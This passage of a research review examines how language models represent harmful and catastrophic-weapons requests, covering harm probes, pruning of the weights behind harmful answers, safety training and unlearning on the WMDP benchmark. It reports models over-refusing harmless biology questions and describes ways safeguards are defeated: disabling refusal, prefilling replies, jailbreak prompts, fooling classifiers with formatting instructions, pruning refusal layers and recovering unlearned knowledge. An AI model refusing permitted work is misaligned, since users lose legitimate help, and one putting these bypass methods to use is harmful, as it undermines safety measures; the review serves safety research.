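The classifiers also relied on clues unrelated to biology. The feature classifier treated a feature for academic formatting, which responded to instructions about word counts, headings and italics, as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. This feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. Bricken and colleagues then added three versions of formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 in total. The feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier both labelled nearly all of them harmless. The raw-activation classifier had learned the same false rule, which was visible only through the features.

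*VFUSE* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to RFdiffusion3, a model that designs proteins. At one layer of the model, the autoencoder features worked better than raw activations for detecting hazardous designs, and some features responded to particular parts of a dangerous protein. The model processes molecular structures, not requests, so this result concerns hazardous biology rather than a user's purpose.

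*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) uses language models' raw activations to detect attempts to get help with biological and chemical weapons. They found that existing probes raise false alarms when a harmless conversation contains a few sensitive terms, because the highest-scoring words dominate the result. Their probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges (a relative increase) than strong earlier probes.

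Because the windows overlap, a single alarming word falls inside 16 of them and can affect all eight of the highest-scoring ones. Adding a training penalty for isolated spikes in harmless conversations helped somewhat. The probe still did worse on long expert discussions full of technical vocabulary, as one would expect if it relies partly on subject matter.

He and colleagues trained separate probes for biology and chemistry. The outputs of the MLP layers gave the best results for chemistry in all three of their main models, while attention outputs were best for biology in two of the three. The datasets differ too much for this difference to show that the two dangers have separate signals. It would be more informative to run the transfer test described earlier, using the biology probe to score requests about chemical weapons.

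### Danger or subject

Several of these signals respond to harmless material on a dangerous subject. In Haiku, one of the bomb features that fed harmful-request features was more active on a question about how to detect a bomb, which Claude answered. Another responded more strongly to a username containing "bomb" than to the words "How to make a bomb".

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured how often a general harm probe makes this mistake. Schwarz computed a harm direction in each of five models from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests taken from two public collections. On a broad test, the directions separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.996. The AUROCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs of requests that shared a subject and had similar wording. In each pair, one request asked for something harmful, such as deploying malware,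 and the other asked for legitimate work, such as analysing malware after an attack.

The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a filter needs one threshold for all subjects. The thresholds from the original data blocked at least 94% of the harmful requests and also 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, with the highest rate in Llama (69 of 70).

The subject term *t* is the same for both questions in a pair about malware, so it cancels when their scores are compared. It differs between a harmless question about malware and a harmful one about a less alarming subject, so the harmless question can score higher.

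The models seem to represent the difference between a request's danger and its subject. Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs, harmful and harmless requests on the same subject, recovered the distinction in the three models used for this test. Classifiers that read only words or letter sequences also lost accuracy on the pairs, so much of the problem comes from training data in which harmful and harmless requests have different subjects. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz checked them by hand. The pairs cover harm in general, and a probe for weapons of mass destruction would probably need matched pairs for training too.

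In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features, which Schwarz did not. DeLeeuw sorted features of Gemma 2 2B into groups, including refusal and hazardous vocabulary, then recorded which groups were active as the model answered or refused 300 prompts about biology. "Dual-use" prompts concern work that could serve either good or harmful ends.

| Prompts (100 of each) | Answered | Refused | Answered with refusal features active | Refused with hazard features active |
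|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 84 | 16 | 82 | 5 |
| Dual-use | 76 | 24 | 76 | 19 |
| Close to hazardous | 33 | 67 | 33 | 39 |

The refusal features were active on 82 of the 100 harmless prompts, or nearly all of the 84 that Gemma answered. DeLeeuw concludes that they may detect biology instead of hazard. They could also be features that respond to almost any text. If the last two columns of the table count only prompts of the kind they name, the refusal features were active on 191 of the 193 prompts that Gemma answered, and every prompt was about biology. Testing prompts about cooking or tax law would have distinguished the two explanations.

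The hazard features did not track danger well either. They were active in 31% of refusals of harmless prompts, 79% of refusals of dual-use prompts and 58% of refusals of prompts close to hazardous. A signal for danger should be highest in the last group. (The first two percentages rest on only 16 and 24 refusals.)

DeLeeuw built the project over a hackathon weekend, and all five models in it are very small. The feature groups are also doubtful, because DeLeeuw chose features whose activity differed statistically between high-hazard and low-hazard prompts without first establishing what they represented. A later look showed that many of the top features respond to general technical vocabulary or to language about governance. The study gives reason to check what a "refusal feature" responds to, but it can't establish how larger models represent biological danger.

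Comparing the models' refusals avoids the problem of feature labels. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 83% of harmless biology prompts and 95% of those close to hazardous, so the subject alone was nearly enough to trigger a refusal. Llama 3.2 1B separated the two groups much better, refusing 30% and 91%. Larger models may make the same mistake less often. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) gave four leading chatbots 73 harmless science prompts worded as a novice might ask them, and found some apparent false alarms from Claude Opus 4.5.

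### Illegal but not catastrophic

A refusal signal could also reflect legality. DeLeeuw tested this with psilocybin, the hallucinogen in some mushrooms. US federal law puts it in the most restricted class of drugs, but growing it could not cause mass casualties. In one set of prompts, Gemma 2 refused 25% or 50% of questions about growing it, depending on the limit on reply length. It refused none of the prompts close to hazardous biology.

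The comparison largely reflects the wording of the prompts. The hazardous prompts in this set described a category, and Gemma hedged on all 22 without clearly refusing. When DeLeeuw replaced them with explicit requests, Gemma refused 67% of those, a higher rate than for psilocybin. The psilocybin percentages also come from three or four prompts each, so 25% can mean one refusal.

Social taboo may also affect refusals. In a comparison of several drugs, Gemma refused a third of the questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms and none about growing cannabis, although federal law put both in the same class. Many US states have legalised cannabis, and people write about it far more openly. DeLeeuw reports a difference in the same direction in a further run with 27 prompts about the two drugs. Llama refused none of the psilocybin questions and 91% of the hazardous biology prompts, so not all small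 models confuse the two.

A feature that responds to nerve agents, pathogens and nuclear devices might represent forbidden technology rather than catastrophic harm, since making a nerve agent is both illegal and dangerous to many people. Illegal drug production would be a good control, because it also involves chemistry and crime but rarely endangers many people at once. The description of one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet refers to making "weapons or drugs", which groups the two together.

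## The weights that produce harmful answers

A model could recognise a bioweapon request as a separate kind of request and still answer it using the same weights it uses for a scam. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same for every prompt. The evidence so far comes from activations, which change with each prompt. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer, set them to zero, and measured what the model could still do.

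### Scoring and removing weights

The search starts from harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in three open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and collected each model's answers to 412 harmful requests. For each answer they computed a loss *L*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. Every weight *W* then received the score

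*I*(*W*) = *W* · ∂*L*/∂*W*

averaged over the answers. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight grows. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −*W*, so the loss changes by about −*W*·∂*L*/∂*W*, or −*I*. For example, a weight of 0.02 with a derivative of −3 has a score of −0.06. Removing it would raise the loss by about 0.06 and make the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores are therefore the ones that contribute most to harmful answers. (The estimate treats each weight alone, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination.)

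Many of those weights also help the model write ordinary English. The group scored all the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and removed the highest-scoring ones from the list. That left about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, or roughly 40,000 weights in Llama.

Removing these weights (pruning) greatly reduced harmful answers in most tests. Each cell in the table shows the score before and after pruning. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and willing answer.

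| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation plus a known jailbreak prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented harmful exchanges before the request | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Zeroing the same number of random weights of the same size had essentially no effect, so the choice of weights matters. Pruning the next weights in the ranking also reduced harmful answers, but by less. The method does not isolate every ability, because pruning the weights for trivia answers also weakened harmful answers.

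In the hardest test, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and also prefilled the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer. On held-out requests from the collection used to find the weights, pruning could cut the score by 92% to 97% while lowering trivia accuracy by at most ten percentage points. On a different collection, the pruned Llama still scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 before pruning, and the larger Qwen model scored 0.46. The two results are not strictly comparable because the first uses the best setting from a range and the second uses a fixed one. Still, a pruned model that keeps half its score must have other weights that can produce harmful answers, and some of those could be specific to one kind of harm.

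### One set of weights for several harms

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different harms depend on the same weights. They used examples from one category of harm to identify weights, pruned those weights, and tested the model on another category. They excluded any example that fit both categories. For instance, a request for malware that steals personal data counts as both malware and privacy violation, so they would not use it to find malware weights for a test on privacy.

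Weights identified from malware answers were also necessary for much of the model's hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The group reports substantial reductions in harmful answers for every pair of categories it tested, in all three models.

The sets of weights for different kinds of harm also overlapped. The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. It was consistently higher between two kinds of harm than between one kind of harm and trivia questions, where it was close to zero.

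Malware and hate speech have little in common in subject, vocabulary or the number of people at risk. If a model depends on the same weights to produce both, it would be mildly surprising if it didn't also depend on them to produce instructions for making a nerve agent. The result counts equally against the idea that a model has wholly separate weights for catastrophic answers and the idea that it has wholly separate weights for each subject.

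The finding does not rule out a separate mechanism for catastrophic-harm requests alongside the shared one. The five test categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation, with no category for mass-casualty weapons. The test with 256 invented exchanges used a broader benchmark, HarmBench, which includes requests about chemical and biological weapons, but the published scores are averages over all 400 of its requests.

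There is also a logical gap. Suppose a harmful answer needs a shared set of weights *G* and a set specific to its category, *M* for malware or *B* for bioweapons:

malware answers need *G* and *M*

bioweapon answers need *G* and *B*

A search based on malware answers finds *G* and *M*. Pruning both stops the model from writing about bioweapons, because *G* is gone. If *B* exists, it stays intact but has no effect without *G*, so the outcome is the same as if *B* didn't exist. Transfer between categories can therefore establish that *G* exists, but not whether *B* does.

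Looking for *B* would require the subtraction that Orgad and colleagues used to protect harmless abilities. A researcher would find the weights for catastrophic answers about biology, exclude those the model also needs for ordinary harmful answers about biology, and prune the rest. If this impaired only catastrophic answers, including ones about nuclear or chemical weapons, the model would have a separate mechanism for producing them. The code is public, but the method needs written-out harmful answers, and the group found that using fewer than 50 often damaged the model's general abilities. Few laboratories will want to generate dozens of detailed weapons protocols, and a small model may not know enough to write real ones.

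Activations seem to contain both a general harm signal and signals specific to each category of harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) takes the direction for each category and removes the part along the general harm direction. Steering along what remains still changes how harmful the model judges a prompt to be and whether it refuses. In most categories, it also strengthens the general harm signal in later layers, even though the two directions are perpendicular where the steering takes place. A signal specific to bioweapons could therefore start out separate and then feed into the general one, so that little of it remains by the time the model writes its answer.

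Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investment tips, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The conference abstract of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* argues that this happens because harmful abilities are compressed into shared weights. But in the researchers' experiment, pruning the weights for harmful requests before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment only in some cases, and by much less than pruning weights identified from the bad advice itself. Complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment therefore apparently depend on different weights.

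The shared weights may also be tied to subjects that a model has learned to refuse. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered nearly all of them but apologised first in 73% of cases. Such damage is likely for financial requests because models learn to refuse some of them, such as those about insider trading. Nobody has reported the same check for harmless virology questions. If pruning damaged answers to those more than answers to harmless questions about fraud, that would suggest the weights are partly tied to the subject.

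### Writing, refusing, explaining and detecting

Orgad and colleagues tested whether recognising harm and producing it depend on the same weights. They compared four abilities: writing a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm with a yes or no. For each ability, they pruned the weights it seemed to depend on, then tested the other three.

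| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen-14B, before | Qwen-14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

The "after" columns show the effect of pruning the weights for harmful answers. The models lost almost all of their ability to write such answers but kept most of their ability to recognise harm, though Llama now classified a third of harmless requests as harmful. These figures depend on prefilling. Without it, the pruned models refused nearly every request to explain a harm, so the researchers had to write the start of the reply to test what the models could still explain.

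Pruning the refusal weights instead had the opposite effect. Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 85% to about 10%, and it wrote harmful answers fluently. Together, the two pruning results are the best evidence that refusing harmful requests and producing harmful answers are separate.

The overlap between the sets of weights is less informative. The Jaccard index was below 0.033 for every pair of abilities, so two sets of equal size would share at most about 6% of their weights. For refusal and harmful answers, however, the method guarantees a low index. Orgad and colleagues chose refusal weights in two ways. The first takes the weights with the most positive scores on harmful answers, which cannot overlap with the harmful-answer weights because those have the most negative scores. The second takes about 2,600 times as many weights as the harmful-answer set contains, so the index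 cannot exceed about 1/2,600.

Detection is the ability that matters most for a category of catastrophic requests, and its results are the hardest to interpret. In Qwen, the group found weights whose removal made the model answer "no" whenever it was asked if a request was harmful, yet it still refused 81% of the harmful requests. The model's refusals may not depend on the judgement it reports in words. But it also answered "no" about harmless requests, so pruning may have removed its tendency to say "yes" without changing its judgement. In Llama, the group found no such set of weights, because every attempt to prune detection also damaged trivia answers and the coherence of the text.

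Recognising harm may therefore rely on the same circuits as general language understanding, at least in Llama. A category for mass-casualty requests would then be part of the model's ordinary knowledge, like its knowledge that nerve agents are weapons, and a search for dedicated safety weights would miss it. In the detection test, the model only classified requests as harmful or not, so the test could not show whether it distinguishes requests about pathogens from requests about scams.

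Refusal also depends on a smaller part of the model than harmful answers do. In Llama, pruning refusal weights in five consecutive layers worked as well as pruning them in all 32. In the two Qwen models, it took six and seven layers. No comparably short stretch of layers held the weights for harmful answers.

### What safety training changes

A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as a chatbot. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their chat versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. Linear probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests in the base models, and chat training did not systematically improve the probes' performance.

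Refusal did change. To measure it, Weng and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into scores for possible next words:

refusal evidence = log Σ e^(scores of refusal words) − log Σ e^(scores of compliance words)

They recorded how much each attention and MLP step raised this number, and subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. A step that pushes every prompt equally towards refusal therefore scores zero. After chat training, the total contribution of the MLP steps rose in all 18 pairs, while the total for the attention steps rose in 12. The last quarter of the network supplied a median of 64% of the positive MLP contribution, up from 23%.

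The group usually measured base models on the plain prompt and chat models on the prompt in chat format, which could account for some of the difference. In six pairs, they used the same input and position for both versions, and the total MLP contribution still rose in all six, though its distribution over the layers varied. The measure also counts words, so a model that had only learned to open with "I can't" would score well on it.

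The division of labour has a structural side. As *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out, an MLP neuron cannot compare words in the request, so any safety signal it writes at the start of the reply must build on information that attention has already brought there. (The paper goes further and says that neurons can't directly detect a harmful token, which seems too strong, because a neuron can respond to the word "sarin" at that word's own position.)

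Safety training also changes the weights that produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues measured how far pruning could reduce harmful answers under prefilling without lowering trivia accuracy by more than five percentage points. In Llama, pruning could reduce them by 47.5% in the base model and 92.2% in the chat model. They take this as evidence that safety training gathers the weights for harmful answers into a small set, separate from the model's other weights.

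Qwen fits this pattern less well, because its base models already reached about 93%, compared with 94% to 96% for the chat models. Orgad and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included examples of safe behaviour. This is plausible, since pruning made the Qwen base models refuse far more often. If so, a model described as "base" may already have learned some safety behaviour, and a category found in it might still come from safety rules that people wrote.

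The clearest evidence comes from the saved versions of OLMo-3-7B that Maruyama and Pace used to track harm directions. The last column shows results from the same test with refusal disabled, to exclude reductions caused only by stronger refusal.

| Stage of OLMo-3 | Reduction under prefilling | Same, with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37.1% | |
| Further pretraining | 46.4% | |
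| Training on long texts | 70.4% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate sample replies, and preference optimisation trains it to favour the better of two replies. The last column suggests that supervised fine-tuning mainly taught OLMo to refuse, and that the weights for harmful answers became separable only with preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning added little. When a loss of up to ten points of accuracy is allowed, preference optimisation reaches 94.1% and reinforcement learning 95.6%, while supervised fine-tuning remains at 38.5%.

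Preference optimisation came after supervised fine-tuning, so the change could be due to the method, the data, or simply more safety training. Orgad and colleagues say that finding out which would take a controlled experiment. The result also depends on model size. In Qwen chat models, the weights for harmful answers were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with some loss at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Current frontier models are much larger, and nobody has published this test on one.

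### Whether separate rules could create a category

If safety training can reorganise a model's weights around harm, it could also create a category for catastrophic harm that pretraining did not. That would depend on what the training rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same refusal to a pathogen request and a scam request. A model that represents only harm in general will do as well on this training as one that also represents catastrophic harm, so the training does not encourage a separate representation of catastrophic harm.

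Training pushes a model to represent catastrophic-harm requests separately when the rules require different replies to requests that are otherwise alike. For example, a developer might want the model to describe a common scam in detail to a user who trains bank staff, but never to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, whatever reason the user gives. A model with one harm signal and one threshold would make mistakes on such requests, and training would correct them.

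The correction could teach the model separate strict rules for pathogens and nerve agents, each attached to a subject it already knows from pretraining, rather than a general category. To find out, a researcher could train two copies of the same base model on the same requests, none of them about nuclear weapons. One copy would be trained with a single rule for all harm, and the other with a stricter rule for biological and chemical weapons. If the second copy also treated nuclear requests more strictly than the first did, its stricter rule would have spread beyond the subjects it was trained on. As with the probe tests, the prompts would have to include ordinary crimes of similar severity. No such comparison appears to have been published.

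Weng and colleagues' results suggest that a category created this way would most likely appear in the later steps that turn recognition of harm into refusal. Chat training strengthened those steps and left the recognition much as it was, so new rules would probably act there first. A category confined to those steps would be fragile. In Llama, anyone with access to the weights could remove it along with refusal by pruning the same five layers.

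## Where hazardous knowledge is stored

Knowing how a pathogen spreads is different from recognising that a request about it is dangerous. A model could keep its facts about dangerous pathogens among the rest of its biology and still flag the request. It could also refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent without knowing how. Where the facts are stored therefore can't show whether a model has a category for catastrophic requests. But if a model stored all kinds of weapons knowledge together, apart from ordinary science, that would be a category of a sort, and safety training could attach a rule to it.

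Most of the evidence on how models store hazardous knowledge comes from unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge from a model. If a model stores facts by subject, removing its knowledge of biological weapons should also damage its knowledge of harmless virology but not of chemical weapons. If it stores them by danger, the reverse should happen. There is some reason to expect results that fit neither pattern neatly, since Orgad and colleagues could not prune the weights for trivia answers without also weakening harmful answers.

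### A benchmark for hazardous knowledge

Researchers usually measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). The questions cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Publishing a test on how to build weapons would be dangerous, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads up to a hazardous task, is closely related to it, or forms part of it. One sample question is about which mutation often arises when poliovirus adapts to cell culture, which a vaccine researcher might also need to know. Some overlap between the benchmark and ordinary science is therefore deliberate.

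Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. Models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. If a model stored the most dangerous biology separately from the moderately dangerous kind, unlearning would probably affect the two differently.

More than half of the questions in WMDP are about cybersecurity and have little direct connection with mass casualties. They cover skills such as finding flaws in software, which an attacker could use to attack a power grid or to steal card numbers. The biology and chemistry questions are more relevant here.

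### Removing knowledge with RMU

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which researchers still compare later methods against. RMU needs hazardous text for the model to forget and ordinary text for it to keep. Li and colleagues used the biology papers behind WMDP's questions and hacking material from code repositories as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text.

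RMU starts by choosing an early layer, such as the seventh in the chat model Zephyr-7B, and drawing a random vector *z* of length one, which stays fixed. Training then minimises

forget loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖*x*(new) − *m*·*z*‖²

keep loss = average over ordinary tokens of ‖*x*(new) − *x*(old)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α·(keep loss)

where *x* is the activation at the chosen layer, before or after the change. The number *m* sets how large the random activation should be, and α sets how strongly training protects ordinary text. For Zephyr they were 6.5 and 1,200. Only the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two before it change. When the model reads about viruses, those layers now put out a large, meaningless activation, and the later layers can't do much with it.

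This procedure does not involve finding where a fact is stored. An earlier version steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, until the group found that the effect came from making the activations larger and that a random direction worked equally well.

The side effects are more informative. The table shows how much of its accuracy above 25% each model lost. MMLU is a general exam in many academic subjects.

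| Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 84% | 89% | 82% |
| Virology (MMLU) | 97% | All | 63% |
| College biology (MMLU) | 11% | 8% | 2% |
| Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | None | 10% | 2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 50% | 64% | 40% |

After unlearning, Zephyr's score on ordinary virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and its score on ordinary computer security fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. The virology score fell by a larger proportion than the hazardous biology score. The hazardous chemistry score stayed at 45.8%. Li and colleagues had left chemistry out of the unlearning because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities, so the chemistry questions serve as an accidental control. One would expect this pattern if the model stores facts by subject.

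The table is weaker evidence than it looks, though. RMU scrambles the activations of any text that resembles what it trained on, and a virology exam resembles papers about viruses much more than a chemistry question does. The table may therefore partly measure how closely the questions resemble the training text in the model's first few layers, regardless of where the answers are stored. The Wikipedia articles also provided little training signal to preserve virology.

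Li and colleagues had prepared ordinary biology papers as examples of knowledge the model should keep, but RMU worked better when they used Wikipedia instead, apparently because training on ordinary biology brought the hazardous knowledge back. If that explanation is right, the model uses many of the same internal components for both kinds of knowledge.

### Searching for a smaller set of weights

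Later methods try to find the parts of the model that matter for hazardous answers before changing anything. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of prompts, one intact and one corrupted, and estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the difference between the answers. They added up the contributions of the connections into each MLP layer and chose the ten layers with the largest totals. They then made the model worse at hazardous biology by training only the weights in those layers, and froze the 1% of those weights that mattered most for text the model should still handle well.

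To check whether the choice of layers mattered, the procedure was repeated with the same number of randomly chosen layers, and again with the layers that had contributed least.

| Part of the model edited | Hazardous biology | Questions to keep | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 76.3% | 60.3% |
| Largest contribution | 43.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Random | 50.0% | 47.1% | 47.0% |
| Smallest contribution | 55.1% | 44.1% | 45.1% |

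Editing randomly selected layers produced almost four-fifths of the drop in hazardous biology knowledge that editing the chosen layers did, so choosing the right layers mattered mainly for preserving the model's other knowledge. Editing the chosen layers lowered the MMLU score by three points, compared with 13 for the random selection, and only that edit removed more hazardous biology than material the model should have kept.

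This is fair evidence that hazardous biology depends on some parts of the model more than others, although it rests on a single random selection. It is a long way from a separate location. Ten layers are nearly a third of the model's depth, and accuracy on the questions to keep still fell by 24 points. The changes covered about 3.2% of the parameters, whereas Orgad and colleagues found that about 0.0005% of the same model's parameters did much of the work of producing harmful answers. (Sadhu and colleagues were not looking for the smallest possible set, so the true gap may be narrower.)

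Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, treat the overlap between dangerous and useful knowledge as a logic problem. They find one circuit that the model needs for the answers it should forget and another that it needs for the skills it should keep, and write each as a logical formula. Take a case with three neurons:

hazardous answer = *A* or *B*

useful skill = *A* and *C*

Blocking the hazardous answer requires switching off both *A* and *B*, but keeping the skill requires leaving *A* and *C* on, so the two goals conflict only over *A*. The method trains neurons like *B* only to forget, and neurons like *A* to forget while preserving the skill as far as possible. Chen and colleagues report that this produces better forgetting and changes fewer parameters than earlier localisation methods on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

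The share of neurons in conflict is not a good measure of how entangled hazardous biology is with ordinary biology, because none of the skills that Chen and colleagues chose to keep requires virology. Those skills were working out what a pronoun refers to, judging the sentiment of a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and simple logic. The method would count a neuron that stores harmless facts about viruses as safe to remove, so the neurons it marks for forgetting could be ones that store biology in general.

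*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses null-space projection, comes closer to the right comparison because its WMDP experiments include harmless academic texts among the material to keep. The method inserts a small matrix after the MLP step in some layers and changes it by an amount *E* that disrupts the processing of hazardous text but barely affects the other material.

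They do this by finding the directions in which activations on the material to keep are close to zero. If *N* is the projection onto those directions, and the columns of *H* are the activations on hazardous text, the most that a permitted edit can do is

*E*·*H* = *E*·*N*·*H*

If *N*·*H* is zero, no permitted edit affects hazardous text. In a model with two numbers per activation, ordinary virology might be (3, 0) and hazardous virology (3, 1). A permitted edit could then use the second number but not the first. If ordinary virology is the material to keep, the size of *N*·*H* relative to *H* would measure how far the model represents hazardous biology separately from ordinary virology, whether or not unlearning succeeds.

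The method outperformed earlier ones on WMDP, so *N*·*H* was presumably not close to zero in the models tested. This does not show that the models have a distinct representation of danger, because a difference in vocabulary between the two collections would be enough to distinguish the hazardous text, as with the harm probes.

### Low scores with the knowledge still in place

A model that scores 25% on WMDP may have lost the facts, or something may be blocking the route from the question to the facts. The clearest demonstration of the second possibility changes no weights at all. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) sort the text to forget into topics and record the model's average activation for each topic at an early layer. When a prompt arrives, a small separate text encoder checks whether it is close to one of those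 topics. If it isn't, the model runs as usual. If it is, the method computes

*x*′ = (*x* − α*v*)·‖*x*‖ / ‖*x* − α*v*‖

Here *v* is the direction for the matching topics, with the part they share with ordinary text removed. Subtracting *v* turns the activation away from the topic, and the fraction rescales the result to the activation's original length, so later layers receive an activation of normal size.

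Adding the gate to Zephyr-7B lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. With RMU, the scores were 28.2% and 57.5%. The gate leaves every fact in the weights, and switching it off restores the original model. A drop to chance with almost no side effects could therefore occur however the facts are arranged inside the model. The side effects are small because the encoder detects the topic of a prompt and the gate leaves prompts on other topics alone, a method that would work just as well for cookery as for hacking.

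As a partial check, Sadhu and colleagues repeat the attribution after unlearning and measure how much the contributions changed. One method that redirects activations lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 76.3% to 62.1% but changed the contributions by only about 4%, so the circuit behind the answers was still intact. A large change is weaker evidence, because the largest came from a method that also reduced MMLU accuracy to 29.5%.

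Compressing a model can expose hidden knowledge too. To save memory, developers often round each weight to one of 16 levels, which erases any change smaller than the gap between levels. After one simple form of unlearning, compression raised Llama's accuracy on hazardous biology from 26% to 31%. Chance could explain part of this small gain, but rounding can't teach a model biology, and the gain is what one would expect if the unlearning had hidden the knowledge with many tiny changes.

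The most useful test of whether unlearning has removed knowledge is relearning, in which researchers fine-tune the model on related text and measure how much of the knowledge returns. When Li and colleagues applied the unlearning method RMU to Mistral-7B and then trained the model on the hacking text, its performance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions recovered. This result alone doesn't show that the knowledge was still in the model, because the text could have taught it the answers again.

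Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They fine-tuned the model on some of the facts it had supposedly forgotten, then asked about other forgotten facts that it could not have guessed from those. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the model must still have had them.

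For *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran hundreds of small experiments with different unlearning techniques. Almost all of them made the model worse at predicting the target text, but relearning usually reversed this immediately. They suggest this happens because unlearning leaves the relevant circuits dormant. A dormant circuit has no effect on the output, so training can't detect it or weaken it further.

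Their own method wakes these circuits up. It trains a copy of the model to relearn the material, works out on the copy which changes would damage that knowledge, and applies those changes to the original. It also filters the changes weight by weight:

update = *g*(forget) if *g*(forget) and *g*(keep) have the same sign, otherwise 0

where *g*(forget) is the gradient for unlearning and *g*(keep) is the gradient for doing well on other text. A weight therefore changes only when the change should help with the text to keep, or at least not harm it. This filter accounted for most of the method's 40% advantage over an earlier technique built to resist relearning.

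The filter could not have worked if every weight that mattered for the target text had needed the opposite change for all other text. Some separation must therefore exist, at least in these models, which had between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. But the text to forget was molecular biology in general and the text to keep was the rest of a broad collection, so the separation is between biology and other subjects. The experiments did not address the harder question of whether dangerous biology separates from harmless biology in the same way.

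### Hazardous knowledge and toxic language

Toxic language, such as abuse and slurs, is more a tendency in how a model writes than a body of facts. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that removing toxicity and removing hazardous knowledge require different unlearning objectives. The two may therefore have different forms inside the model.

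For hazardous knowledge they used a version of RMU that compares the directions of activations and ignores their lengths. Applied to toxicity, the same objective reduced it by only 2% to 3%. They then trained a toxicity probe at each of nine layers, three early, three in the middle and three late, and minimised

(*x*₁·*p*₁)² + (*x*₂·*p*₂)² + … + (*x*₉·*p*₉)²

where *x*ᵢ is the activation at a layer and *p*ᵢ is that layer's toxicity direction. This pushes the activations for toxic text to a right angle with every one of the directions. It reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%. One direction would not have been enough, because the toxicity direction turns as text passes through the model. In Llama, most pairs of layers had directions with a cosine below 0.5.

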